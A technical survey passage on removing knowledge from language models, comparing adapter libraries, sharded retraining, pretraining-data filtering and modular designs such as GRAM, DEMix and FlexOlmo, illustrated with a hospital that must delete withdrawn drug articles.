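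### AdapterSwap: deleting web pages from four language models

Fleshman and colleagues were the first to show directly that this approach works for a language model's knowledge. They used about 1.06 million web pages from 21 sites, including Wired, NPR and Booking.com, and trained one LoRA adapter per site for each of four base models with about 7 billion parameters. The adapters had rank 64 and covered all the linear layers, and each was trained for ten passes over its site's pages.

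To test an adapter, they gave the model the first half of a page and measured how well it predicted the second half. Their measure was perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction, while a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

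The router used a Gaussian mixture model, which represents each site as a bell-shaped cloud of points. Fleshman and colleagues computed embeddings for pages they had held out from each site and compressed them with linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions that best separate labelled groups. They then fitted one cloud per adapter. For each new page, the router picked the adapter whose cloud was densest at that page's embedding. Its first choice was right 69% to 81% of the time, compared with 45% to 53% when they used principal component analysis, which compresses embeddings without using the site labels.

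| Base model | Right adapter | Router's first choice | Top two averaged | Top three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

Averaging the top two adapters was far worse than using the first choice alone, even though the right adapter was among them 82% to 88% of the time. This is an extreme case of the interference described in the previous section. The adapters had nearly memorised their pages, and diluting an adapter even slightly probably disrupts its ability to predict a memorised page word for word.

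The results with the right adapter are also evidence about whether one adapter can absorb a publisher's archive. Each adapter covered more than 50 million tokens on average, and Mistral-7B gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 71%. Perplexity tended to be better for smaller sites. However, these results come from predicting the rest of a page from its first half, which is easier than answering a pharmacist's question about the page.

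Fleshman and colleagues tested deletion by removing pages from an adapter's training data, retraining the adapter, and asking the model to complete the removed pages. They also tested access control by leaving all the adapters in place but preventing the router from choosing the right one.

| Base model | Before removal | Adapter retrained without the pages | Right adapter blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
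| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 | 28.2 |

Perplexity rose sharply in both tests, but less after retraining than after blocking. The smaller rise is expected, because the retrained adapter had still learned the site's style and subject matter from its other pages. The comparison doesn't include the base model with no adapter, so it's unclear how much of the rise comes from losing the page and how much from ten rounds of training on other text.

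Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less computation than training on the whole collection, but that figure is for a small site. If training time is proportional to the number of pages, retraining would take about 12 times less computation for Eventbrite, the largest site, and 100 times less for the PLOS journals, the smallest. Averaged over pages, the saving would be about 18 times, because large sites contain more of the pages.

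In a last experiment, Fleshman and colleagues divided news articles from 2020 by month and compared three ways of updating Falcon-7B with each new month: continuing to train a single adapter, retraining a single adapter on all the months so far, or training a new adapter for each month. After each update, they measured perplexity on the first month's articles.

The adapter that kept training forgot the first month quickly. Retraining one adapter on everything worked better, but perplexity still rose as the adapter had to hold more months. With separate adapters, perplexity stayed constant, as expected, because the first month's adapter never changed and the experimenters always loaded it. In practice, the router would also have to select that adapter.

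### What perplexity misses

Fleshman and colleagues chose page completion to find out whether a model had trained on particular pages and remembered them, and it suits that purpose. It is a poor test of whether the model still knows a particular fact, because perplexity averages over every token.

Suppose a withdrawn passage has 500 tokens, one of which gives a drug's maximum dose. After deletion, the model has a perplexity of 15.4 on the passage but still gives the correct dose a probability of 90%. If the model had lost the dose, that probability might be 1%. The average log probability would fall by $\ln(90)/500$, or 0.009, and perplexity would rise from 15.4 to about 15.5. A perplexity test would therefore barely detect a difference that a pharmacist asking for the dose would notice immediately.

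A model can also lose the wording of a page but retain its facts. To check for this, the hospital would have to ask about the withdrawn facts in several ways and compare the answers with those from an adapter that was never trained on the articles.

### Blocking an adapter without deleting it

Sometimes the hospital wants to withhold documents from some users but not others. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for this, aimed at company chatbots. The system trains a separate LoRA adapter on each set of documents that has its own access permission, and stores the documents' embeddings with the adapter. When a user asks a question, a router that needs no training compares it with the embeddings of only the adapters that the user may use, and loads the closest matches. If more than one adapter is loaded, the system combines their outputs in proportion to their similarity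 scores.

According to the code documentation for Huawei's *AC-LoRA*, $n$ sets of permissions have $2^n$ possible combinations. A company with ten restricted collections could therefore use ten adapters instead of the 1,024 separate models it might otherwise need to serve every kind of user.

Lazier and colleagues describe the result as a strong guarantee of isolation. It depends on keeping forbidden adapters out of the computation. A user can't prompt the model into revealing a document if none of the weights in use were trained on it. This requires that the adapters' training sets don't overlap and that the base model was trained only on public data. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) later formalised ways to determine whether a model respects its users' different permissions.

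On two datasets, AC-LoRA matched or exceeded the leading methods for mixing adapters. Averaging adapters gave very poor results in AdapterSwap, but the tests were different. The AC-LoRA tests measured answer quality, which can stay high despite some dilution, and AC-LoRA gave more weight to the adapters most relevant to the question.

When a user lacks access to the most relevant adapter, the system warns that the best information may be inaccessible. This warning slightly weakens the isolation, because an employee who asks about plans to close a clinic could infer from it that a restricted document on the subject probably exists.

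Access control also leaves the adapters' contents unchanged. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train adapters for different levels of disclosure, such as full answers or answers with personal data masked, and a secret token determines which adapter the model uses. Revoking a token changes only what its holder can see.

### What scattered deletions cost

A division into shards saves most when the withdrawn documents are together. Suppose $K$ documents fall at random into $N$ equal shards. By the same reasoning as for the 40 articles scattered over 20 clusters, each shard escapes them all with probability $(1-1/N)^K$, so the expected number of adapters to retrain is

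$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{K}\right)$$

This is Bourtoule and colleagues' formula for a batch of deletions, converted from documents to shards. With 21 adapters, as in AdapterSwap, it gives the following:

| Scattered withdrawals | Adapters to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 |
| 21 | 13.5 |
| 40 | 18.0 |
| 63 | 20.0 |

Ten scattered withdrawals reduce the saving from 21 times to about 2.6 times. If all ten documents concern one topic and the library has an adapter for it, the hospital retrains only that adapter. At 63 withdrawals, or three per adapter, 95% of the library needs retraining. This agrees with Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at about three requests per shard.

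The formula applies when the hospital collects requests and handles them together. If it retrained an adapter after each of the 40 withdrawals, it would need 40 training runs instead of 18. Waiting saves computation, but withdrawn articles stay in use longer unless the hospital suspends the affected adapters.

Bourtoule and colleagues suggest using any knowledge of who is likely to request deletion. The hospital could train small, separate adapters on material from publishers with short licences, and larger, shared adapters on material from publishers with permanent licences.

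Subtracting a document's contribution without retraining would take even less computation. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that classify images, text or tables. The method stores what the model learns as sums over the training examples, within a small frozen structure, so deleting an example means subtracting its share. One version removes an example's label but keeps the example itself. Including full rebuilds, assumed to be needed for one deletion in 200, this version deleted 4 to 483 times faster than SISA on tasks with few categories, and its accuracy was within two points of SISA's on 11 of 15 datasets. A second version learns the structure without any deletable examples, so it can remove both the label and the example. Neither version works for a LoRA adapter, because the adapter's weights are not a sum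 of separate contributions.

### The exact guarantee

Let $W$ be the frozen base model, $D_i$ the documents for adapter $i$, and $T$ the training procedure, including its random choices. The adapters are then $T(W, D_1), \dots, T(W, D_N)$. Suppose a withdrawn article $x$ is in $D_j$ and nowhere else. The hospital erases adapter $j$ and trains a replacement from new random numbers:

$$T(W,\, D_j \setminus \{x\})$$

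The resulting library has the same probability distribution as one the hospital built without $x$ from the start. This is exact unlearning. It follows from how the hospital trained the library, so the hospital doesn't need to test the model's answers to establish it. But it holds only if $x$ did not affect the base model, the other adapters, the router or the way the hospital grouped its documents.

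According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), the SISA guarantee is exact only when deletion requests don't depend on the model's outputs. If publishers try the assistant and withdraw the articles it quotes most fully, the selection of remaining articles carries information from the old weights. The paper restores a guarantee for such cases by assigning documents to each shard independently.

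Articles can survive deletion in several places.

AdapterSwap's router learns from sample pages of every site, and its compression step is fitted to all the samples together. If the hospital used this design and removed only the departing publisher's cloud, the compression step would still reflect that publisher's articles. The hospital would have to refit both the compression step and the clouds, which is quick. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training a component to weigh their models' votes but decided against it, partly because a deletion could force them to retrain that component too. Arrow and SpectR avoid the problem by routing with the adapters' weights, but a router based on stored embeddings keeps a trace until someone erases the embeddings of that publisher's articles.

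If the hospital has merged an adapter into a copy of the base model or averaged it with other adapters, deleting the adapter's file doesn't remove it from the merged model or the average. A smaller model trained on the assistant's answers may also have learned the articles' content without being trained on the articles themselves, and it needs retraining too.

Old copies are a particular risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack by someone who has access to a language model both before and after exact unlearning. By comparing the two versions' predictions, the attacker can extract significantly more of the deleted text than from the old version alone. If the hospital has already given its adapters to other clinics, deleting an article could make that article easier to recover. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) show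 that deletion can also expose other people's data. They prove that for certain specially chosen tasks, an attacker who controls a few data points and asks for their deletion can reconstruct almost the whole dataset, even if the system retrains perfectly each time. This result may not apply to language-model adapters.

The hospital will probably have trained its adapters on generated summaries and question-answer pairs. It also has to delete any text generated from a withdrawn article, including text used to train another adapter. If the model was using the publisher's adapter when it generated the text, even questions about someone else's article could contain that publisher's facts. The hospital can trace those facts only if it records which documents and adapters were used to generate each text.

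**Other shards may contain duplicates.** Publishers often carry the same press release or abstract. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, the web collection from which Fleshman and colleagues drew their 21 sites (*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, 2021). Slightly altered copies matter too. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) counts them as part of the training data because the model has seen the content either way. The hospital should search its other adapters' documents for near-copies, though it may keep any that another publisher has licensed to it separately.

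Such a search can't guarantee that the model will never reproduce the text. In an experiment reported in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers identified passages a model could complete word for word, removed every training passage that shared a run of words with them, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete some of the passages exactly. So if the assistant can finish a sentence from a publisher's article, that alone doesn't prove the hospital failed to delete the article.

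Deleting an adapter can't remove what the base model learned about the articles in pretraining, so S3T's guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. The hospital may not be able to check whether the pretraining data included the articles, because it didn't choose that data.

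## What if the base model already knows the topic?

If a manufacturer withdraws a drug and the hospital deletes the drug's adapter, the assistant may still recommend doses of it, because an ordinary base model has probably trained on encyclopedia entries, news reports and research papers about the drug. When only a publisher withdraws its material, the base model can keep what it learned from other sources, but removing a whole topic means removing that knowledge too.

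One solution is to filter the topic out of the pretraining data, train the base model on the rest, and then train an adapter on the removed documents. Deleting the adapter leaves a model that never trained on those documents, so the exact guarantee also covers pretraining. This works only if filtering keeps the base model from learning the topic and a small adapter can learn it from the removed documents.

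### How well filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological weapons. About 8% of the pretraining documents contained at least two terms from a list, and the strictest filter removed all of these documents. Another version used a small classifier to let harmless ones back in during the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

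When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer to a question without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the kind of text filtered out of their training data, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back, which matters to a hospital that will train many more adapters on the same base.

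Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, ran a test closer to the hospital's case. They removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep biology. They compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases inside them. Models can learn from short passages. The earlier model GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from quotations scattered through English pages.

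Hiding the medical passages worked much better than removing whole documents. The largest model trained with those passages hidden predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the full training computation. For the model trained with whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. Both filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

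Later results in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) are less encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, then fine-tuned it on papers from PubMed, a biomedical database. After only 100,000 tokens, or about 20 articles of 5,000 tokens each, it predicted PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Hiding medical passages instead of filtering out documents raised the number of tokens needed to 230,000, and combining document filtering with occasional training steps that made medical text less likely raised it to 2.09 million.

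This result doesn't necessarily contradict the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' tests, because the two groups measured different things. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, a little fine-tuning could teach the filtered model the style and vocabulary of research papers, which the unfiltered model had seen less of because it had trained on educational web pages. That improves prediction without necessarily teaching many medical facts. O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and asked about particular facts, which probably take longer to relearn.

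### Putting the topic back

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested the second half of the plan. They wanted one model that could offer virology to a vetted laboratory, for example, and withhold it from everyone else. They divided the training data into general *core* text and several specialist topics, and compared four methods:

- *Filtering* trains a separate model from scratch for each combination of topics.
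- *FT-LoRA* trains a base model on core text only, freezes it, and trains one LoRA adapter per topic. The adapter's training data mixes core text with the specialist text.
- *GRAM*, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds a small feed-forward module for each topic to every layer and trains the modules along with the rest of the model during pretraining.
- *MaxEnt* trains an ordinary model on everything and then tries to suppress the unwanted topics. It makes the model's predictions on those topics as uncertain as possible while preserving its performance on the rest.

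FT-LoRA is an adapter library on a filtered base. GRAM gives each topic a removable part too, but it needs only one phase of training. For an input $h$, a GRAM layer's feed-forward output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h)$$

where $E_i$ is the module for topic $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which modules are on.

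When a virology batch arrives, the core and the virology module make the prediction together in the forward pass. In the backward pass, which computes the updates, the program always updates the virology module but updates the core weights only with a probability called the *auxiliary spread*. Lowering this probability keeps more of the virology knowledge in its module.

On a core batch, the program always updates the core weights. With a second probability, called *core robustness*, it also turns on one randomly chosen module and updates it. This prepares the core to work with or without the modules.

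GRAM's core therefore differs from a filtered base. In the main experiment the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so about half of the virology batches also changed the core weights. Deleting the virology module does not undo those changes. Even with a spread of zero, virology could influence the core indirectly, because some core batches would pass through a module trained on virology. A hospital that needs exact removal should use adapters on a filtered base instead.

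### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measured how well each model predicted text on a topic, then converted the prediction error into a *compute ratio*. They trained an ordinary reference model on all the data and recorded how its error fell during training. The compute ratio is the fraction of that training the reference model needed to reach the same error as the model under test:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad L(s) = A\,(s+s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

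Here $L(s)$ is a curve fitted to the reference model's error after $s$ training steps, with fitted constants $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$. The final errors of the tested model and the reference model are $\ell$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict the topic equally well. For a topic the developer wants to remove, a lower ratio is better.

Suppose the reference model finishes with an error of 2.80 on virology, and a filtered model has an error of 3.00. If $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the ratio is

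$$\mathrm{CR} = \left(\frac{2.80}{3.00}\right)^{1/0.1} = 0.50$$

The error is the logarithm of perplexity, so these values correspond to perplexities of 16.4 and 20.1. A ratio of 0.50 means that the reference model reached the filtered model's error halfway through training, not that the filtered model knows half as many facts.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM's two settings, auxiliary spread and core robustness, on a small model trained on children's stories. Raising auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89. With no core robustness, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on. At the highest core robustness, the core depended on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. The researchers recommend moderate values for both settings.

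### Removing four specialist topics

The main experiment used models with about 800 million parameters. The core data had 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, program code and general scientific papers. The four topics, with about 40 million tokens each, were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language. The core data included papers in the same format as the specialist ones, so that a model couldn't gain much on the specialist topics just by learning the format.

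Roland and colleagues tested each method in five configurations, one with no specialist topics and four with a different topic alone. They then ran a relearning test on every removed topic, fine-tuning the model on about 500,000 tokens, or 1.3% of the topic's training text. The table gives their average compute ratios.

| Method | Core text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
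|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

Adapters on a filtered base did about as well as GRAM on the core text and the topics they kept, and slightly better at removal. MaxEnt had the lowest score on removed topics before relearning, but a little fine-tuning brought that score most of the way back to the reference model's, which shows that MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

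FT-LoRA and GRAM also needed less computation, each using about as much as one complete training run, while filtering took five. Both predicted text on the kept topics better than the filtered models did. In GRAM's case, this may be partly because its training sampled specialist text at three or four times its share of the data.

The averages combine very different results for individual topics. With only the virology adapter active, the compute ratio was 0.10 for Lisp, 0.60 for nuclear physics and 0.72 for cybersecurity. The core text included ordinary program code and general scientific papers, which probably taught the model much of what it needed to predict cybersecurity papers. A filter can remove the specialist papers, but removing the text that teaches this shared knowledge would damage the core. Medicine would have the same problem, because a model that has learned how blood clots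 can predict much of an article about warfarin.

The adapters also suited the task well. Each had about 49 million parameters, roughly 6% as many as the whole model, and adapted only the feed-forward matrices. At Thinking Machines' rates of two bits of capacity per parameter and one bit per token of training data, each could hold about 98 million bits, more than twice what 40 million tokens would require. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that their small specialist datasets and single pass through the data favour LoRA, which may fall behind when there is more to learn.

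### Keeping several topics at once

The adapters did much worse when several were active. Roland and colleagues compared the compute ratios with only the virology adapter active and with the adapters for all four topics added together.

| Method | Core, virology only | Core, all topics | Virology, virology only | Virology, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-LoRA | 0.948 | 0.761 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
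| GRAM | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.985 | 0.948 |

GRAM lost a little performance, although it had never trained with more than one module turned on. The summed adapters lost far more, on both the core text and virology. In Aharon and colleagues' merging tests, shrinking the sum recovered much of the lost performance, so a better merging method might have helped here too.

Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for GRAM's advantage. In a separate test with smaller models, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters, and the compute ratios changed little. The advantage may therefore come from training all the parts together, not from the structure of the modules.

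### When half the labels are missing

Filtering depends on labels that show which documents are about the topic. To test what happens when many labels are missing, Roland and colleagues removed them from half of the training data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated unlabelled text as core text, so the base model learned from about half of the specialist documents. GRAM kept all its modules on for unlabelled text and updated every part of the model.

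| Method | Core text | Topics removed | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.986 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.986 | 0.854 | 0.857 |
| GRAM | 0.957 | 0.600 | 0.760 |

A model trained with half of a topic's data filtered out still got most of the way to the reference model, and deleting an adapter couldn't remove what the base model had already learned. GRAM did far better than these two methods before the model was fine-tuned to relearn the topic, but that fine-tuning closed almost two-thirds of the gap.

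The proposed explanation is an *absorption effect*, which researchers observed in earlier work on gradient routing. *Gradient routing* describes the method as letting the user choose which parts of a network learn from which data. Once the labelled virology text has made one module specialise in virology, updates from similar unlabelled text may fall mostly on that module. The core would then learn less virology, even though the program no longer protects it. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether this explains their result.

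They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might label every article with "warfarin" in the title but miss hospital discharge notes that use a brand name. If only articles are labelled, the warfarin module might not absorb what the model learns from the notes.

### What changes with model size

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three topics. The table gives the average compute ratio for the removed topics, before and after relearning.

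| Parameters | Filtering | FT-LoRA | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.665 → 1.051 | 0.652 → 1.024 | 0.704 → 1.089 |
| 400 million | 0.500 → 0.661 | 0.489 → 0.658 | 0.517 → 0.719 |
| 800 million | 0.491 → 0.579 | 0.476 → 0.566 | 0.494 → 0.613 |
| 2 billion | 0.427 → 0.474 | 0.415 → 0.459 | 0.434 → 0.502 |
| 5 billion | 0.419 → 0.449 | 0.410 → 0.437 | 0.420 → 0.448 |

Removal became more effective as model size increased for all three methods, and the differences between the methods were small. The results for the models with 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run, whereas those for the smaller models come from three.

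Part of the improvement after relearning comes from the design of the test. The relearning sample stayed at about 500,000 tokens per topic while the training data grew. That was more than a fifth of a topic's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with more text could recover more. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms, which the compute ratio doesn't show because it compares each model with a reference of the same size.

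GRAM's compute ratio for virology, the topic it kept, broke the trend, jumping from 1.018 at 2 billion parameters to 1.506 at 5 billion. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined updates. In the smaller models, updates from core text diluted what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by sampling specialist text more often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the dilution but kept the extra sampling. A check with 200 million parameters supports this explanation, since the fix alone raised the ratio for kept topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed it for removed topics. The jump is therefore not evidence that GRAM learns better at larger sizes.

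### From predicting text to answering questions

These experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they would answer a pharmacist's questions correctly. The models also had no post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Roland and colleagues don't know whether post-training would preserve or weaken the separation between topics. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any of its production models, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

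Rathi and Radford give some evidence from filtered models without adapters. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to chat and asked them common health questions. The models that had been trained with medical passages hidden gave far fewer correct answers than the unfiltered model. Some of their answers were incoherent, and others were fluent but wrong, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer. A hospital that deletes a drug's adapter could get similar incoherent or wrong answers from a filtered base model.

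The researchers then taught the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained on text with the medical passages replaced by a placeholder refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The hospital should therefore test both kinds of question after it deletes an adapter, especially if its base model was trained with whole documents removed.

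### What a filtered model can infer or look up

A model can sometimes work out a fact that no sentence in its training data states. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a model that learned facts in English and then continued training in Persian. The researchers removed every Persian sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, and the model still got many of those facts right in Persian. The model recalled fewer facts when they removed every Persian sentence about the fact's subject, although it could still draw on the same English knowledge. Removing a similar amount of other text made almost no difference. The researchers suspect that the model had connected the two halves across neighbouring sentences.

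The evidence can also be spread over many documents. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites earlier work in which language models inferred a hidden value from indirect evidence scattered through their training data. If the hospital filters out every statement of a drug's maximum dose but leaves thousands of case reports that list what patients took, the base model might still learn the approximate maximum. To remove the dose reliably, the filter would have to remove the case reports too, which would also remove whatever else the model could learn from them.

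Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and put a paper's abstract containing the answer before each one, and the filtered models did well. This is a weakness if the aim is to prevent misuse, because an attacker who finds the right document can supply it, but for the hospital it is mostly an advantage. A pharmacist treating someone who still has the withdrawn drug at home could paste in the drug's old leaflet and ask about side effects. The hospital could also give only trusted users access to a collection of such documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest.

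### Choosing the topics in advance

The main practical difficulty is that the developer has to choose which topics to leave out before pretraining begins. The hospital can't know which drug a manufacturer will withdraw next year, and it probably can't afford to pretrain a new base model each time. It would need another organisation to supply a base model that was pretrained without the right topics.

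Such a supplier could leave out all of medicine, and the hospital could put it back with separate adapters for different groups of drugs. But medicine is a much larger topic than any that Roland and colleagues removed. Their four topics together made up 1% of the core data, while Glarou and Jaggi filtered out 20% of their tokens to remove medical content. Removing 20% of the same 16 billion tokens would leave the adapters 3.2 billion to restore, 20 times as many as in the experiment. The hospital could split this material among many adapters, but much of it, such as how the kidneys clear a drug, would be relevant to nearly all of them. The hospital would have to repeat that shared knowledge in every adapter or leave it in the base model, which would make the removed drugs easier to infer.

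## Do modules built in during pretraining separate knowledge better?

If the developer builds the modules in during pretraining, the hospital could avoid repeating shared knowledge in every adapter. A single training run could store that knowledge in shared weights and each source's own facts in weights that the developer can remove.

Deleting weights trained on only one publisher's articles removes those articles cleanly, but such weights learn nothing from other publishers. Training the same weights on every publisher's articles lets a cardiology journal improve what the model learns from a pharmacology journal, but the weights keep traces of both. None of the designs in this section removes a source more cleanly than deleting an adapter from a frozen base, though some allow more learning across sources, and one of them can treat millions of articles as separate sources.

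### DEMix: one expert for each domain

In *DEMIX Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced each feed-forward layer of a transformer with eight full-sized copies, called experts, one for each domain, such as medical papers, court opinions or product reviews. Every training document had a domain label, and its text passed only through that domain's expert. The attention weights and token embeddings were shared, so they were trained on all eight domains.

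When the model reads new text without a label, it estimates the domain from the words so far:

$$p(D=j \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_{<t} \mid D=j)\,p(D=j)$$

An expert gets more weight if it has predicted the text well so far, or if its domain was likely from the start. The developer removes a domain by leaving its expert out of the mixture.

Gururangan and colleagues compared removing a domain's expert with retraining the model with old books in place of that domain's text. The table gives the perplexity of their smallest model on the removed domain (higher is worse).

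| Domain | All experts | Expert removed | Retrained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing the medical expert took the model about two-thirds of the way to the retrained one. The shared weights had also learned from medical papers, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten the domain. In a test with a 28-million-parameter model, *Gradient routing* found that removing a DEMix expert unlearned the topic only when every document on it had a label.

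Separation also hurt performance in some domains. In the largest models, the news expert had a perplexity of 13.3 on its own domain, worse than an ordinary model's 12.5, and the Reddit expert had 30.6 against 28.4. The computer science expert did better than the ordinary model, with 12.2 against 13.5. Gururangan and colleagues think the news and Reddit experts did worse because their domains overlap with others and gain from sharing weights. Articles from different medical publishers would overlap even more.

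### FlexOlmo: experts trained apart

DEMix trains all its experts in one run, so one organisation needs access to all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, let each data owner train an expert separately:

1. A developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each owner copies the model's feed-forward parts to create a new expert. The owner freezes the public model and trains the new expert beside it on 50 billion tokens of private data.
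3. The owner also trains a router vector $r_i$, which starts as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents. For a token with activation $x$, the expert's score is $r_i \cdot x + b_i$. The bias $b_i$ is negative, because each expert has only competed with the public one during training and would otherwise be chosen too often.
4. The developer puts the experts into one model and stacks their vectors to form the router. To remove an owner's data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and vector.

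The frozen public expert keeps the new experts compatible. A version trained without it averaged 38.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 46.7 for the full method.

With four experts and some extra router training, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model of the same type trained on all the data together reached 51.5, but used twice the computation. With equal computation, and therefore half the data, the jointly trained model scored 46.3. Keeping the owners' data apart therefore did little harm at equal computation, although joint training made better use of the data when given twice as much computation.

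Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert guarantees complete removal of its data because, as with adapters, no other part of the model was trained on that data. This guarantee depends on two conditions.

The first condition, as with adapters, is that the data doesn't also appear in another part of the training data. Shi and colleagues designed their datasets to be disjoint, but took the news, creative writing and public sets from the same web collection and used a classifier to separate them. If the classifier missed a news article, the article stayed in the public set, and deleting the news expert can't remove what the model learned from it there.

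The router must also be free of the deleted data. FlexOlmo's optional router training adjusts all the vectors together, using public documents that a classifier chose because they resemble each owner's data. If an owner leaves after this step, the other vectors still reflect that owner's documents. The developer would have to restore the vectors from before this step or repeat it without that owner.

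When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news articles and changed little on unrelated tasks. This is weak evidence about whether the model lost factual knowledge, because a model can write a convincing news article without knowing what happened. The public model alone also scored 76.0 on the news-writing test, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo, so most of the skill the test measures didn't come from the news expert.

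### Shrinking experts into adapters

Each FlexOlmo expert has 4.33 billion parameters, or 8.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) compresses the experts after training. It subtracts the public model's weights from each expert's, takes the singular value decomposition of the difference, and keeps only the largest $r$ components, which form a LoRA adapter of rank $r$.

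At rank 64, the news expert shrank to 92.9 million parameters, and its average score on general tests rose from 44.6 to 46.3. Choosing a different rank for each of six experts reduced the whole model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised its average from 45.5 to 47.2. Scores on knowledge tests tended to peak at lower ranks than scores on reasoning tests, and only the maths expert lost accuracy.

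These scores don't show that the small experts kept the content of their documents. At Thinking Machines' rates, 92.9 million parameters can hold about 186 million bits, while 50 billion tokens of news contain about 50 billion bits. The compressed expert must have lost nearly everything specific to individual articles, and the general tests didn't detect the loss. For the hospital, which needs exact doses, the result mainly shows that full-sized experts waste space on general skills.

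### Gradient masking: reserving part of one model

Another approach keeps a single model and controls which of its weights each document can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a few neurons and one attention head in each layer for a topic they wanted to remove. (A neuron here is one of the hidden units in the feed-forward part.) The labels then determined what each batch of text could use and update:

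| Training text | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

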